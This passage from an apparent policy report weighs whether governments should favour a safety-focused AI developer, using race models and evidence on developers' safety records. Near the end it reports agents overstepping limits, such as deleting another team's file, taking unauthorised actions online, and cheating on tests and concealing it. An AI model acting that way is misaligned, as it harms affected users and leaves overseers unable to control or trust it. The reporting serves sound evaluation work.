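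IFP recommends extending the American lead at the same time, to gain time and leverage. The two aims conflict if the agreement limits capability, because the United States would reach each threshold first and China could catch up while American labs were showing that their safeguards were adequate, as in a one-sided pause. A limit on speed would preserve the lead, since both countries would slow down by the same proportion. Washington therefore has reason to prefer a limit on speed and Beijing a limit on capability, and they would have to settle that disagreement before inspections could begin.

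## Should a government give a safety-focused AI developer a head start?

On the evidence available in December 2026, a government should not give a head start to a named company. A head start makes AI development safer only if the recipient is more careful than its rivals and stays careful afterwards. Nobody can yet reliably check whether a developer is more careful than its rivals, and the support itself may make the recipient less careful. Rewarding any developer for safety work that inspectors can verify is more promising, although it would not slow the race by itself.

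A government is closer to the textbook contest designer at home than abroad, but it isn't entirely neutral. It buys AI for its armed forces, and wanting better weapons gives it a reason to prefer faster development. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes how companies that once broadly prohibited military work now seek it.

### What a government can offer

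Most kinds of support can work as a head start or as a handicap on rivals, depending on the terms.

| Support | Works as a head start if | Works as a handicap on rivals if |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computing power | The developer gets a fixed amount free | The developer pays less than its rivals for each chip-hour |
| Contracts | The government pays a fixed sum in advance | The government adds a share to whatever the developer invests |
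| Licences | The developer may start training earlier | Rivals must pass extra tests for every model |
| Government data | The data improves one model once | The data makes every later training run more productive |
| Security help | The government pays a bill the developer would have paid anyway | The protection makes each unit of research more valuable to its owner |

As before, a modest head start in a lottery contest lowers only the recipient's effort, whereas a handicap on rivals lowers effort on both sides. Security help stops copying, but in the earlier example of leaked progress, closing the leak also gave both sides more reason to spend.

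A fixed grant also helps less as the race gets more expensive. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic raised more than $81 billion when it sold shares to the public on 19 November. A government grant of $1 billion would add little more than 1 per cent to that. Priority access to scarce chips, or a licence that rivals have to wait for, could matter much more.

### The case for a favoured developer

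The main argument for a head start is that a developer with a secure lead can spend months on testing and still finish first. This depends on the race having a finish line, because in Fudenberg and Koh's model of an endless race, a longer lead never makes the leader more willing to pause.

Another argument is that fewer serious rivals would put less pressure on each developer. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which raises its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays AGI. If more firms share the same total resources, each puts a larger fraction of its share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to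 end in catastrophe.

The number of firms also determines whether each expects to gain from achieving AGI. Above a critical market size, firms keep racing even though they expect achieving it to leave them worse off. Suppose success is worth 100 to the winner, every firm loses 200 in a catastrophe, and the chance of catastrophe is 40 per cent. Achieving AGI is then worth 60 − 80 = −20 to the winner. But a firm that drops out still faces the expected loss of 80 if a rival achieves AGI, so it may as well compete for the expected gain of 60. Dziuda gives the same explanation in UChicago Harris's (2026) account of the paper. Two of the three economists work at Harris, a public policy school.

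In this model, giving every firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but the effect on the chance that AGI goes wrong when it arrives depends on the number of firms. Extra resources can lower that risk when there are few firms, because each can do more safety work alongside its research, but they raise it once the number of firms passes the critical size. Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, instead of simply taxing or restricting resources.

 

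Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues' result on resources does not justify a grant to one firm in a crowded market, because it concerns support for every firm. Even in the favourable case, AGI arrives sooner, which leaves less time for safety research done elsewhere.

The model more directly supports a public project. A government-sponsored developer that puts safety before speed could offer a safer route to AGI and lead private firms to act more cautiously. The government would also set the project's rules itself instead of guessing at a company's character. But the project would add a competitor, so it helps only if its caution reduces risk by more than the added competition increases it.

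Other models weaken the case for consolidation. Polborn (2025) finds that the danger comes from having at least two competitors, and that adding more competitors makes them less reckless. In that model, the most reckless player alone determines which levels of activity can be an equilibrium. If that is right, restraining the least careful developer may achieve more than helping the most careful one. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that competition can cause premature deployment, but that firms may also hold back to learn from their rivals' experience.

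Gan's conclusion is almost the opposite of the head-start proposal. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, no lab could get ahead, and each lab's research would move the whole industry closer to danger. In the model, labs then slow to the pace they would have chosen if they had decided together. Gan notes that real releases fall short of this because they come late, leave some research private and also reach foreign rivals.

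### What the support does to the race

The effect of a head start depends on the safety-focused developer's position in the race. If it is behind, a modest head start brings it closer to the leader, which may speed up in response, while a large enough one ends the contest. If the developers are level, a head start for either lowers total effort. Rivals that fall behind may also take more risks, though the experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han provides only weak evidence of this.

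Developers will also compete for the head start. Suppose two equal developers are in an all-pay auction and each values winning at 100, so together they spend 100 on average. Giving one of them a head start of 50 cuts their average total spending to 50 and is worth 50 to the recipient. If the government gives the head start to whichever developer looks safer, and looking safer is itself an all-pay auction, the two will spend another 50 on average competing for it, which brings the total back to 100. The government will have turned half of the racing effort into something useful if looking safe takes real safety research, but that effort is wasted if it goes into lobbying and well-written reports.

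Once a developer has the head start, it has less reason to keep its promises. Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026, which is one of the criticisms reported in *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026). The change shows that a government can't treat a published policy as permanent. Anthropic had close competitors, though, so its decision doesn't prove that a company with a secure lead would do the same. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, thinks the company's safety policy was never adequate, because it focused on future catastrophes at the expense of present harms.

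Incumbents may also shape the policy to suit themselves, and Fudenberg and Koh cite critics who expect government intervention mainly to protect established firms. A leaked Anthropic draft of a federal AI bill shows how hard this is to judge. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, found it stronger than a rival bill in some ways and weaker in others, and not clearly better than no bill because it would have overridden so much state law. A company might support such a law to shut out competitors, but Bueno de Mesquita points out that it might also want common rules so that it can take more care without falling behind.

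Even the choice of safety measure favours some firms. The French developer Mistral told Axios that one set of safety grades penalises open-weight models, whose users can add their own controls. Mistral sees a danger in a few companies deciding in private what is safe for everyone else.

### Which developer is safer?

Suppose one developer would have a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe if it won the race, and its rival a 20 per cent chance. Without government support, each is equally likely to win, so the overall risk is 12.5 per cent. Support raises the recipient's chance of winning to 80 per cent. The last column shows how often the government must pick the careful developer for its support to lower the risk.

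| Effect of the support on behaviour | Risk if it picks the careful developer | Risk if it picks the careless one | Accuracy needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 8% | 17% | Above 50% |
| The race speeds up, adding 2 points to each developer's risk | 10% | 19% | Above 72% |
| The careful developer's own risk doubles once it has support | 12% | 17% | Above 90% |

If support raised the careful developer's risk above about 10.6 per cent, even a government that always chose correctly would make matters worse. So the accuracy a government needs depends on how the recipient behaves later, which is harder to observe than its current record.

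A contest can help an employer learn which workers are more capable. An AI race mostly shows which developer is faster, so the government would need separate evidence of how careful each developer is. The most detailed public evidence of this is about Anthropic.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's assessment of misalignment, the risk that its models pursue goals nobody intended. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or training were good. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples missing from the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring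 was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

If risk is low only because capability is limited, a government learns little about which developer to trust with more capable models. The review was also fairly light, since the reviewers relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. The company could have vetoed publication, although it redacted nothing.

METR had much more access for its next assessment, but the result was still hard to use. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again found that the catastrophic risk had been low in July, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic writes these thresholds itself, and its *Risk Report* (2026) updates this one.

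METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. That worry is reasonable in a race, so competition makes safety harder to verify in public. Government inspectors could see the evidence without passing it to rivals, but they would still have to interpret it, and METR found that much of it had several plausible readings.

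Detailed scrutiny of one company doesn't show whether it is safer than another. A developer that lets in outside evaluators exposes itself to criticism that a closed one avoids. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) offers a better basis for comparison because Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in the same pilot study of the risks from AI agents working inside their companies.

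Expert opinion doesn't settle the matter either. On 18 November, Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) announced *The MisAnthropic Statement*, a public statement against the company, shortly before its share sale. Signatories accuse Anthropic of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control. They also accuse it of weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for self-serving regulation. More than 1,000 people signed within a week, including Nobel laureates, safety researchers and people who want AI built as fast as possible.

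Because that coalition is broad, its criticism is harder to dismiss as factional, but the signatories don't name a safer developer. Jacob Coxon, who did research at both Anthropic and OpenAI, said publicly in September that the two companies cared more about beating each other and foreign competitors than about safety (Fortune, 2026). His complaint doesn't distinguish between them. Mowshowitz considers Anthropic's safety culture relatively strong but still inadequate, and adds that a company can be the best of the alternatives without being good enough. Being the best of the alternatives might justify a small advantage, but a company would have to be good enough to be trusted with a lead that nobody can challenge.

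Test results allow direct comparison of developers. In December the security firm Gray Swan published its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five runs of each variant. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

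| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models that cheated least, but the gap between the two companies' best scores is small. Each score is an average over 25 scenarios, so a model that always cheated in just one would score 4 per cent. The scores of Google's two models are much further apart than those of Google's better model and OpenAI's. The test is therefore better evidence about particular models than about the companies that make them, but a government that gave a head start would be favouring a company for years.

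Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, argues that such results should be taken seriously because small-scale cheating may predict worse behaviour when more is at stake. The leaders did less well on other tests. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reported that all five frontier models cheated when the UK's AI Security Institute tested them on cybersecurity tasks in July. Most did not admit it when asked. In August, Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, reported that agents built on Anthropic and OpenAI models had taken unauthorised actions online during a British evaluation. Newer models may behave better, but safety rankings that depend this much on the test and the month are a weak basis for giving one developer a lasting advantage.

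### Rewarding a result instead of a company

A government could instead offer support to any developer that meets a safety standard. It would not have to predict which company will be careful, and it could withdraw the support from one that stopped meeting the standard.

Suppose two equal developers compete in a lottery contest for a prize of 100, and each normally spends 25. The government can give 10 units of computing power either to a developer it names or to any developer that completes 8 units of verified safety work.

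| Policy | Cost to the government | Developers' racing spending | Each developer's race score | Verified safety work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No support | 0 | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| 10 units to a named developer | 10 | 40 | 25 | 0 |
| 10 units to any developer that does the work | 20 | 30 | 25 | 16 |

The 10 units save a developer 10 of its own spending whatever its rival does, so both developers do the 8 units of safety work. The named developer also saves 10, which it could spend on safety but is not required to. Neither policy slows the race, since the scores stay at 25 in every row. To slow it, the government would also need a speed limit that binds every developer.

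The standard has to be hard to fake, and harder still as the reward grows. Suppose passing an audit costs a careful developer 4, while faking a pass costs a careless one 12. A reward worth 10 attracts only the careful developer, but a reward worth 20 attracts both, so passing no longer shows which developer is careful. A decisive head start would be worth a large part of the prize, which could make any existing test worth faking. Small, renewable rewards are safer, and the government can increase them as its inspectors improve.

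*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes a more ambitious form of conditional support, in which an intermediary would arrange for labs to share computing power and data for a fee. The fee would be set to cover the extra risk of catastrophe from the faster progress that sharing allows. A lab that cheated would lose access to later deals. In the model, labs do best by being honest as long as sharing is worth much more than the fee and arranging deals among themselves would be difficult. The threat of exclusion would be weakest late in a race, when a lab that expects to win soon has little use for future deals.
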